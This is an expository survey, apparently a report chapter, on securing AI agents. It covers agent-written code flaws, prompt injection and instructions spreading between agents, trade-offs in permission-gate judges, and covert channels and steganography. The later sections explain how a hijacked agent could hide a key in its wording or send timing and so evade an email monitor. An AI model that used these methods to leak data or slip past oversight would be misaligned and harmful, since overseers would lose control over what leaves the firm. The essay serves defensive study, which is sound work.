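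The firm would have to rewrite the order-tracking program, or at least the parts that touch the database. It would also need the right policy, since the monitor will enforce a bad one just as reliably, as McCann points out. The supplier's clerk isn't a program, so an email to the clerk would still be outside the language's control once the monitor had allowed it.

### Asking the author for a proof

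In 1997 George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, another way to shift the burden. The supplier of a program must attach a proof that it obeys the recipient's policy, and the recipient checks the proof with a small program. This check is mechanical, even though finding the proof may be hard. Anderson required a reference monitor to be small enough for people to analyse completely, and a proof checker can meet that requirement more easily than software that has to determine what arbitrary code does.

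Proof-carrying code suits AI agents because the recipient doesn't have to trust the code's author. A language model can write the proof along with the code, and if the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it.

Pérez-Acle notes that this approach, too, must leave out infinitely many safe programs. That matters less than it sounds, because the firm needs only one clean-up function that does the job and has a proof. If the agent can't prove its first version safe, it can write a simpler one.

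A proof covers a mathematical description of a program, so someone must check that the description matches the software that runs. McCann's theorems have machine-checked proofs, but the evidence that the implementation agrees with them is a test on more than 70,000 random inputs, which found no disagreements.

The larger problem is that the specification may be incomplete. Suppose the firm demands a proof that the clean-up function never deletes an order less than seven years old. The agent supplies the proof and the checker accepts it. The function then deletes an eight-year-old order that a customer needs for a warranty claim. The proof was correct, but the specification didn't cover warranties.

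A program can meet a detailed specification and still have a security flaw. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real security flaws, removed the code around each one, and asked agents to write it again from a description of what it should do. They worded each description to fit both the flawed code and the repaired code, so a proof that a program met the description would be no evidence of whether it had the flaw.

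In one task, an agent running the model Kimi-K3 had to write code to import archives of YAML files. The specification required the code to parse each file but left the method open. The agent chose a setting that makes the parser execute certain commands embedded in a file, so a hostile file could exploit the code. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests.

### Flaws in code that agents write

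The full benchmark has 450 tasks because agents had to rebuild the code around each flaw at three scales: a function, a file and a larger part of the project. Wu and colleagues tested six agents and ran real attacks on the code they wrote. Depending on the agent, the code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest.

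These rates don't apply to everyday code, because the researchers picked places where human programmers had already made a mistake and favoured flaws that took extensive repairs. Some of the researchers work on Qwen, one of the six models, and used it to help write the tests and specifications, though it ranked in the middle of the six. But *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports a similar result from another benchmark, SecureVibeBench, which has 105 tasks based on past flaws in C and C++ projects. The best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure 23.8% of the time.

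Reminding agents about security helps. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained 15 to 17 points, and a fourth gained only one.

The agents did best where good programming practice was enough to make the code secure. They avoided memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, in 34.3% of attempts. They succeeded in 0.7% of attempts when security depended on an unstated policy about which data to withhold, and their scores on those tasks stayed very low even with the reminder.

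Agents can also copy flaws from existing code into new code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, one whose existing code was secure and one whose existing code was similar but flawed. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when the existing code was flawed. In 96 tasks that involved adding a web application next to unrelated ones, flawed neighbouring applications made an average difference of only 3.4% compared with having none. When asked to explain their insecure choices, the agents attributed 76.5% of them to following other code in the project.

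A flawed commit can affect other code through other agents even if nobody attacks it. If the office agent commits a careless database query, another agent may later copy the pattern into a part of the program that the office agent had no permission to edit.

### How much reviewers and tools catch

Many firms check new code with static analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep, which search code for known kinds of flaw without running it. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) applied Semgrep to 675 security-related changes that AI tools had proposed to software projects. Semgrep flagged new problems in 15.4% of them. That figure would be a good estimate of the share of flawed changes only if Semgrep's results were reliable.

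Static analyzers such as CodeQL and Semgrep aren't very reliable. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), researchers checked AI-written samples by hand, each for one specified flaw, and found 39% of them vulnerable. CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerable samples, and Semgrep missed 46%. About a third of CodeQL's warnings and half of Semgrep's were false.

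*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared warnings from the static analyser Semgrep with the results of real attacks on web applications that a DeepSeek model had written. Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the applications that the attacks broke. On another benchmark, analysers caught 80% to 93.8% of the insecure programs, but the benchmark's makers had chosen its tasks because analysers flag the solutions.

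Language models seem to be better reviewers than CodeQL. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable. CodeQL caught none of them. When asked to review 89 of the pieces for security, the models that had written them caught 70. Sun and colleagues found much the same with coding agents.

| Checker | Flawed code it examined | Share it caught |
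|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Samples that researchers labelled by hand | 34% |
| Semgrep | The same samples | 54% |
| Semgrep | Web applications that attacks had broken | 32.4% |
| CodeQL | Code that Z3 had proved vulnerable | 0 of 90 |
| The models that wrote the code | The same code, except for one piece | 70 of 89 |
| The agents that wrote the code | Their own insecure solutions in C and C++ projects | 69.9% |

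The last two results look better than they are, because the reviewers received only flawed code. A model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%, so these tests don't measure the false-block rate. A model that reviews its own code may also miss the flaws it missed while writing it. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, different models avoided different flaws. For 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models produced working, secure code, while the best single model did so for 25.1%. That suggests a second model would make a useful reviewer, but no model succeeded on the other 56%.

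All of these checkers were designed to find security flaws, which let an attacker misuse a program. The clean-up function may have none. It deletes the records it was written to delete, but the firm still needed them. To catch this, a reviewer has to know which orders the firm needs, which isn't in the code. If the firm can write down which orders it needs, it can also enforce that rule at the database. A monitor there would check each deletion as it happens, so nobody would have to predict the function's effects from the commit.

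## Judging messages whose effect depends on the reader

A reviewer of the clean-up function needs facts that aren't in the code, but those facts exist when the agent commits the code. With an email, some of the facts the reviewer needs may not exist yet, because the clerk decides what to do only after reading it. The firm can test the function on a copy of its database, but it has no equivalent way to test how the clerk will respond to an email.

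### Three emails to the supplier

Not every email is this hard to judge. Suppose the office agent, which may write to one address at the supplier, drafts three emails:

- The customer-list email has the firm's customer list attached.
- The forecast email tells the supplier to expect double the usual orders in spring, because the firm has won a contract with a certain hospital.
- The warehouse email asks the supplier to send deliveries to a new warehouse.

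The monitor can judge the customer-list email by a rule. If the list carries an information-flow label that forbids sending it outside the firm, the monitor only has to compare the label with the recipient's address. The firm objects to the disclosure itself, so what the clerk does next doesn't matter.

No such rule determines whether the forecast email is acceptable. Suppliers often need forecasts, and a hospital's name isn't secret. Whether the agent may mention the contract depends on what the firm promised the hospital and what the supplier has agreed to keep confidential. Somebody at the firm knows both, and a judge given that information could decide.

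The warehouse email can do harm even if the warehouse is real and a manager has approved the move. The clerk might ask first, or might apply the change to crates already on order, which the old site needs on Monday. Nobody at the firm can look up which the clerk will do. So while a checker may fail on the forecast email because it lacks a fact that somebody has, it may fail on the warehouse email even with every available fact.

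### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity in 2004 as an account of when it is appropriate to pass information on. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, apply it to AI agents. On this account, passing information on is appropriate if it conforms to the norms of the context, and each norm has five parameters:

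| Parameter | Question | The forecast email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who passes the information on? | The firm, through its agent |
| Receiver | Who gets it? | The supplier's clerk |
| Subject | Whom is it about? | The hospital |
| Information type | What kind of information is it? | A contract and the expected orders |
| Transmission principle | On what condition may it pass? | For instance, that the hospital has agreed |

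Changing one parameter can change the verdict, so the same text might be fine in an email to the firm's accountant. Breaking an established norm creates only a presumption that something is wrong. The judge then has to ask whether the norm is worth defending, given the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. A judge can use the theory to work out which facts to look for, but somebody still has to supply the norms.

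Zhang and colleagues use the idea to decide which of a user's personal details to give the short-lived agent that deals with outside services. If a disclosure looks unjustified, the agent can first ask the user for a reason.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the account from disclosing information to acting on a message. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails to an AI assistant, and the emails in each pair differ by a single clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement. One version claims that company policy has already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other says only that an automated reply would be fine.

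Two prompt-injection classifiers scored the emails without access to the user's instructions, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.59. AUC is the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. These classifiers look for phrases such as "ignore all instructions". One trained on pairs like these would probably do better, but it still couldn't determine from the email whether the claimed authorisation was real.

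The assistant should have replied only if the user had asked it to confirm receipts. When the user had asked for this, Llama 3.3 70B replied more than 97% of the time. When the user had asked only for a summary, the model still replied to about half of the emails, and a version trained to resist prompt injection replied to between 85% and 88% of them. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) similarly argues, in formal terms, that a message is not inherently an instruction or data, because the same email can carry a directive in one context and none in another.

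More context can help. In another test, a user delegated one kind of task to an agent, which then received a request of a different kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of such requests when it had no history, and 7.0% after seeing some legitimate requests. For GPT-5.4 the rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%.

Context stops helping when it is the same in the good case and the bad one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that a judge must then treat both cases alike, as the firm's monitor must when it can't tell whether the clerk will check a new address. If the judge allows the message with probability $p$ in each case, then

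$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-block rate} = p + (1-p) = 1.$$

A more capable model can't improve on this without information that tells the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove such pairs always exist, since that depends on what the judge can verify. A call to the manager who signed the contract would settle which situation applies to the forecast email, but no information available when the warehouse email is sent would settle it for that email.

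### When the reader is another agent

If the supplier replaces its clerk with an AI agent, the agent may treat a sentence in an email as an instruction even if the sender has no right to give one. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on everyday tasks in simulated apps. In one task, the user has chosen a new password and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different one. When the models read a message like this from a person with no authority over the task, they obeyed it in 46.2% of runs, compared with 19.5% for instructions planted in records. The senders were all people, and Lia and Dipta leave requests from other agents to future work.

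Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian cite some evidence about messages sent by agents. ConVerse, a 2026 benchmark, places malicious requests inside plausible conversations between agents. These requests compromised privacy in up to 88% of cases and security in up to 60%.

An instruction can also spread beyond the first agent that reads it. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a test with a chain of email agents. The first agent has to acknowledge a meeting. It also receives an untrusted record with instructions to add seven to a ticket number and to include this procedure in its reply for a later agent. Each later agent gets a new ticket number and the previous agent's actual output, but not the original record. If a later agent prints the correct sum, it has adopted an instruction that reached it only through other agents.

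An agent in this chain can pass the procedure on without carrying it out, so a monitor that checked only whether that agent had followed the planted instruction would find nothing wrong. The paper contrasts its measure with a text-similarity guardrail, which scores a message's wording rather than what the next reader does with it.

A firm that runs both agents can decide how one reads the other's messages. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, compares several options. Passing the text on unchanged is simple but lets whoever wrote it steer the agent. Marking it as data takes little effort, though the text may still influence the model. Removing invisible characters and limiting the length, or refusing the text altogether, also loses some legitimate messages. The guide recommends marking the text but says that its own system doesn't yet do this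 reliably. The system's developers have also tested a rule that text from another agent never counts as consent. Under that rule, the firm's bookkeeping agent couldn't approve an email for the office agent to send.

Delegation creates a related problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when one agent hands work to another, the second receives the instruction as if from the user, so anything in it looks authorised. Auto mode's judge checks the task before the handover, while it is still clear that the first agent chose it. It checks the second agent's actions again before the results go back, in case something that agent read has hijacked it.

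None of this protects the office firm if the supplier's agent is the reader. The supplier decides how its agent treats incoming mail, and the firm's monitor can't detect which option the supplier chose.

### Misses and false blocks

For emails that no rule can decide, the firm needs a fallible judge, such as a language model or a human reviewer. Its miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of good actions it stops. Many judges give each action a score, and a gate blocks anything that reaches a threshold. Suppose a judge scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless emails like this:

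| Score | Harmful emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 70 |
| Medium | 25 | 20 |
| High | 70 | 10 |

If the gate blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 30% of the harmful emails and blocks 10% of the harmless ones. If it also blocks emails with medium scores, it misses 5% of the harmful emails and blocks 30% of the harmless ones. It would have to block every email to catch all the harmful ones.

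The trade-off curve gives, for each miss rate $\beta$, the lowest false-block rate that any rule using the same information can achieve. Ray's theorem on which policies a gate can enforce assumed perfect answers to such questions. For imperfect answers, Ray uses a classical result in statistics to identify the best rule. The rule divides the probability of seeing a piece of information when the action is bad by its probability when the action is good, and blocks the actions with the highest ratios. In the table, the ratios are 7 for high scores, 1.25 for medium and about 0.07 for low. The gate can reach intermediate points on the curve by blocking only some actions with medium scores, such as a random half.

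Combining judges or adding another layer of software cannot get below this curve unless it brings new information. Even new information guarantees only that the best possible rule gets no worse, and an actual judge may use the information badly.

These rates apply to a single action, while an agent may take many. Suppose every one of $H$ steps is a violation, the judge applies the same test each time, and its errors are independent. The probability that at least one violation gets through is

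$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

A judge that catches 95% of violations has $\beta = 0.05$. Over 20 steps,

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64,$$

so an agent that keeps trying gets something past this judge about 64% of the time. To keep the risk at 5%, the miss rate would have to be about 0.26%. Most agents aren't trying to break the rules at every step, though. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being a violation, the risk over 20 steps is only about 1%.

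Independence is a strong assumption. If a judge always makes the same decision about the same email, sending it 20 times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. But an agent that learns from each refusal might do better than the formula predicts. Ray proves that a judge's error rates, together with recordings of the agent running without a gate, aren't always enough to determine how likely the agent is to succeed. Two systems can be identical in both respects, yet one stops when the gate blocks it and the other tries a new violation. Telling them apart requires either running the agent with the gate in place or having a reliable model of how it responds.

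### Ray's experiments

Ray first tested 23 judges on the text of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo. Their AUC scores ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models weren't consistently better. The judges saw only the instructions, without the messages or tool results around them, and some attack goals look harmless unless one knows where they came from.

Ray tested the effect of that missing context separately, using 123 pairs of cases with the same action and text. The cases in each pair differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. Three models acted as judges, all small by current standards. The one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) gave the unauthorised case a higher risk score in 116 pairs. The one with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. The one with half a billion gave equal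 scores in every pair.

Ray then calibrated the judges by scoring a set of known violations and setting the threshold so that the expected miss rate stays below a target if future violations resemble the known ones. With a 5% target, every judge blocked everything, partly because each calibration used only about 17 violations, too few to support any other threshold. With a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed 1.0% of the violations but blocked 78.0% of the legitimate tasks.

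Calibration also depends on nobody tampering with what the judge reads. When Ray added a short note claiming an administrator's approval, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points, although the underlying requests hadn't changed.

Finally, Ray ran an agent with a gate in the loop, for 949 episodes in each condition:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
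|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the set of office tasks where no attack ever succeeded, it still blocked 85% of calls, and the agent completed 16.3% of the tasks instead of 26.4%. The drop in attacks with the more lenient gate was too small to rule out chance.

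Blocking also changed what the agent did next. In a smaller rerun of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. The agent had 7 billion parameters and completed few tasks even when nothing blocked it. The experiments show that a gate's drawbacks can be large and its effects hard to predict from static tests, but they are a poor guide to how well the best current models would do as judges.

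### Judges and people in everyday use

Coding agents provide better evidence on larger judges, although it concerns commands more than emails. Claude Code's auto mode uses a quick first check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Anthropic reports that the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 overeager actions, in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Adding the slower check cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false blocks to make the product less annoying to use.

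In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Whether the user agreed is a question about what Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle.

Auto mode hands control to a person or stops after three refusals in a row. This limits how often an agent can try, but if the errors were independent, a 17% miss rate would still let at least one bad action through in about 43% of three-attempt runs.

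The error rates are much higher when the user's wishes are unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that left open how far the agent might go, such as which files it should delete. The judge missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it examined and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Over a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the judge, because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without a check. With those actions included, the miss rate was 81.0%. Ji, Li and colleagues regard their tasks as a different workload from Anthropic's, so they don't see their results as contradicting Anthropic's figures.

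Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to find out why judges fail. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that three agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool's output. The judges had been asked to enforce rules that nobody had given them. Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating which objects the agent might change, and had the judges look at the recorded actions again:

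| Judge | Misses: original request | Misses: scope stated | False blocks: original request | False blocks: scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell together, which moving a threshold can't achieve. The new information gave the judges a better trade-off between the two. Other kinds of help did less. Using a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second check, which the product treats as a block. When several models took the same test, showing the judges the tools' outputs didn't reduce misses overall under the original requests, but it cut them from 9% to 2% once the rules were explicit.

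The added sentences contained exactly the rules that Yang and colleagues used to mark the answers, and a real user would rarely write such useful ones. Still, the result is encouraging for the forecast email, because the judge's job is much easier if the firm tells it which contracts are confidential and who may know about them. But the firm could not tell the judge what the clerk will do with the warehouse email.

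Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that having a person approve each action is safer than auto mode. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a clearly dangerous command replaced one routine permission request in each session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

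The study comes from the company that sells the product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. But real users' behaviour is consistent with the result. They approve 97% of permission requests, which alone proves little because most requests are harmless, but they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to pay more attention to an occasional decision about something they understand than to a long series of commands. That favours asking the manager who knows the hospital about the forecast email, but not about every email the agent writes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

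### When filtering is intractable

Even a judge with clear rules might lack the computing power to apply them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models have no efficient filter. Their main theorem, which concerns filters on a model's input, assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a long series of steps to solve. An attacker can then disguise a harmful request as ordinary text, and a model with enough time can recover it. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't tell the disguised request from an innocent one.

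A companion theorem covers output filters. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a standard of harm such that the new model's outputs are harmful by that standard, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Neither the model nor the filter may consult the standard directly while running, much as the firm can't see an email's effects before sending it.

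Ball and colleagues accept that their models may be contrived, and that an output filter is trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise, but they point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. That is a fair warning about hostile models, though the theorems don't show that ordinary messages are hard to filter. In the study by Yang and colleagues, most of the bad actions broke rules that the judges had never received, and no difficult computation was involved.

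Ball and colleagues also remark that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to judge how harmful it is. This is true of the warehouse email, for reasons unrelated to cryptography. Even a judge with unlimited computing power would have to wait for the clerk to read the email to learn how harmful it is.

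## Covert channels and hidden content in permitted outputs

A judge that reads one of the office agent's emails can at best assess what the text means, but the email may also carry information that isn't part of its meaning. If an attacker has taken over the agent with a planted instruction, the agent could encode part of a password in its choice among ordinary phrasings. The monitor would allow the email, since the address is right and the password doesn't appear in the text, and the clerk would notice nothing. Computer scientists have studied such leaks since 1973, and their results suggest that the firm has a better chance of limiting how much leaks than of catching the leak.

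### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Even if the system prevents all unauthorised access, the program can still harm the customer by failing to do what its owner advertised or by leaking the data to its owner. The customer can use incorrect output as evidence to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves no sign that it happened.

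Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but he had some hope of preventing leaks. He wanted to be able to run any program, however hostile, so that it could pass information only to its caller. He called this the confinement problem, and he sorted the possible leaks by the kind of channel they use:

- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file.
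- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services.
- Covert channels are not intended to carry information at all. A program can vary how hard it works the machine, for instance, and another program running at the same time can notice the difference.

The customer can't block the bill, because the program's owner has to receive a copy, but a dishonest program could encode private data in the amount it charges. Lampson estimated that if the customer restricts the form of the bill, the program can pass on only "a few bits or tens of bits", where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The office agent's emails are a legitimate channel in the same sense.

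Lampson considered several rules that would prevent leaks. Under total isolation, a confined program may not call any other program. This is sufficient but impractical, because the program can't even call the operating system to open a file. The transitivity rule lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. Under masking, the caller determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, which is a legitimate channel, the vendor publishes its prices and the customer works out the amount, much as companies already do with purchase orders. For covert channels, the operating system would have to make the program's visible behaviour match what the caller specified, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk activity.

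None of these rules suits the office agent. Total isolation would forbid every email, and transitivity would require the firm to confine or trust the supplier's clerk. Masking would require the firm to decide the exact text and sending time of each email, leaving the agent little to do. But Lampson also mentioned a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much information the channels can carry.

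### Changing terms and the price of closing a channel

Lampson's terms have since changed meaning. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen reported that researchers by then used "covert channel" for storage and timing channels, and treated Lampson's legitimate channels as examples of information hiding. Two programs that use a covert channel have no permission to communicate, and do so by affecting something they share. In information hiding, the two parties are allowed to communicate, but they conceal forbidden content inside permitted content.

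Millen proved that an experimental operating-system kernel satisfied a standard formal model of secrecy, then learned that a program with access to secrets could still signal to one without access by using up the disk quota. A security engineer could reasonably call this a gap in mediation, since nobody had counted the quota among the objects to protect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) also describes side channels as incomplete mediation. On that view, the remedy is to list more objects and add more checks. But more checks of the same kind wouldn't help with a message hidden in an agent's email, because the monitor already intercepted the email, checked it against the policy and correctly allowed it.

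Longer lists have another problem, because timing channels come from sharing. When two programs use the same processor, one has to wait while the other is busy, and it can measure the wait. Lampson pointed out that interference doesn't prevent this, because a suitable encoding still gets the message through reliably, though more slowly, however small the effect is. The system could remove the effect by giving each program a fixed share of the processor, but any unused share would be wasted. In a 1975 comment on Lampson's note, quoted in Hook's *Confinement* (2007), Lipner wrote that closing the covert channel seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". One of the simplest remedies Millen had seen was a setting that adds a delay to every system call. A long enough delay reduces the leak to any rate the administrator chooses, but it also slows every legitimate program.

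Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, thought that designers had given up too early on eliminating covert channels. They agreed that a processor shared between levels of secrecy seems bound to either leak information or be impractical, and proposed giving each level its own processors and sharing only specially built disks and network units.

### The Orange Book's guidance

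The US government settled for limits on speed. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, was its standard for judging secure computers. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three rates:

- A channel that can carry more than 100 bits per second is "high". Many terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output.
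- A channel that carries less than 1 bit per second is acceptable in most applications.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

The guideline openly describes these numbers as a compromise. Slow channels are often part of a system's basic design, and removing them can be very expensive or can degrade performance for legitimate users.

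Millen objected that a firm's most valuable information may be a 512-bit encryption key. At one bit per second, the key would leak in under nine minutes. Proctor and Neumann argued that a low rate only postpones the leak. In one of their examples, a channel delivers an answer to a yes-or-no question about every 17 minutes, and each answer has a 25% chance of being wrong. If the answer is repeated, a spy can be 99% sure of it after about five hours. They accepted slow channels only in special cases, such as military data that stops being secret before it can leak, or data with a known price that makes stealing it unprofitable. So whether a rate in bits per second is low enough depends on the size of the secret and how long it matters.

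### Counting the agent's choices

For an email, the natural quantity is the number of bits per message. If the agent can choose among $N$ equally acceptable messages, a reader who knows the code learns at most $\log_2 N$ bits from the choice. To pass on a secret of $K$ random bits, the agent therefore needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{K}{\log_2 N}$$

messages. Suppose the agent has read a 256-bit key that protects the firm's backups, and that each email to the supplier has 1,024 equally acceptable wordings. An email needs only ten places where either of two phrasings would do to reach that number, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Each email can then carry 10 bits, and 26 emails can carry the whole key.

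Suppose the firm replaces free text with a fixed form on which the agent picks one of eight options. Each form carries at most 3 bits, so sending the key takes 86 forms. The firm also has to count choices that aren't on the form. If the agent can decide whether to send a form, it has nine possibilities each time. If it must send the form but can pick the minute within an hour, it has 480.

| What the agent chooses | Possibilities | Bits each time | Occasions needed for the key |
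|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of an email | 1,024 | 10 | 26 |
| One of eight options on a form | 8 | 3 | 86 |
| One of eight options, or no form | 9 | 3.2 | 81 |
| One of eight options and the minute of sending | 480 | 8.9 | 29 |

If an agent can choose the minute at which it sends a fixed-form request, it can encode information in the timing, which undoes most of the protection the form provides. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, therefore combines fixed templates with fixed time windows for outgoing requests and pads messages to standard sizes. It treats covert channels as impossible to eliminate, and its stated aim is to reduce them to a low rate that administrators can monitor.

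This limit holds whatever code the agent and its accomplice have agreed on, because the accomplice can't distinguish more messages than the agent can send. It holds even if the monitor can't interpret the messages or detect the collusion. However, the agent can no longer tell the supplier anything the form has no option for, such as why the spring orders will double.

The bound can't reach zero for an agent that still makes decisions. Metere (2026) points out in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending a message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which concerns a device for monitoring AI cluster traffic, calls it "likely futile" to try to stop even single bits. The channels it lists as remaining include faked failures passed off as hardware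 faults. One bit is harmless if the secret is a 256-bit key, but it is enough to reveal whether the firm won the hospital contract. Capacity limits therefore protect keys and customer lists much better than they protect the answer to a single sensitive question.

Metere's monitor tries to allow free text while limiting how much hidden data it can carry. It removes invisible characters and other features with no legitimate use, and can have a second language model rephrase each message so that the agent's own wording is lost. It also keeps a ledger for each destination, with an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a fixed rate. A scanner estimates how many bits each message could be hiding and subtracts them from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

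Metere, who works for a company in this business, tested the monitor against fifteen ways of hiding data in text, images and sound. It reduced the measured leakage to zero for every method except one involving images, where it could only cap the leakage. These results cover only the methods tested, and rephrasing still leaves the agent free to choose which facts to include. The ledger also depends on the scanner's estimate, so if an agent hides data so well that the scanner finds nothing unusual, the monitor records little or no leakage.

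### Hidden messages that look ordinary

In 1983 Simmons posed the problem of two prisoners who may write to each other only through a warden and want to plan an escape in letters that look innocent. Hiding the existence of a message in this way is called steganography, whereas ordinary encryption hides only what a message contains.

In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that the prisoners can succeed under fairly general assumptions. Their standard of success is that no test $W$ which the warden has time to run can tell the two kinds of letter apart:

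$$\bigl|\Pr[W \text{ flags a letter with a hidden message}]-\Pr[W \text{ flags an ordinary letter}]\bigr| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ becomes negligible as the prisoners' secret key gets longer. For a judge of emails, the first probability is one minus the miss rate, and the second is the false-block rate. So

$$\text{miss rate}+\text{false-block rate}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon,$$

and the judge does hardly better than one that blocks emails at random. The theorem needs several assumptions:

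- One-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.
- The prisoners share a secret key that the warden doesn't have.
- The sender can draw as many samples as necessary of what an ordinary letter would contain at that point in the correspondence.
- Ordinary letters vary enough. In every stretch of a certain length, even the likeliest text must have a probability below one half.
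- The warden has limited computing power.

Hopper and colleagues regarded the supply of samples as the weakest point. Their proof requires a perfect source, but a person can't produce independent versions of the same letter on request.

Secure steganography may not require one-way functions. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford called them necessary in the journal version of the paper, but Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) later presented a system with unconditional security in *Provably Secure Steganography Does Not Necessarily Imply One-Way Functions*.

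A language model is a better source of samples than a person, because software can run it on the same prompt any number of times. The theorem proves that a method exists, but the office agent might be unable to carry it out. The agent would also need to share a key with its accomplice, and if that key arrived in a planted instruction, the monitor may have a copy. Even so, the firm can't assume that an email contains no hidden message just because a judge finds nothing odd in it.

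The theorem doesn't weaken the capacity limits, because a hidden message can use only the variety that ordinary messages already have. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which is about preventing the theft of a model's parameters, sets the 2002 theorem beside a bound of this kind. If the hidden messages follow exactly the same statistics as ordinary ones, they can't carry more bits on average than the entropy of the ordinary messages:

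$$H=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i},$$

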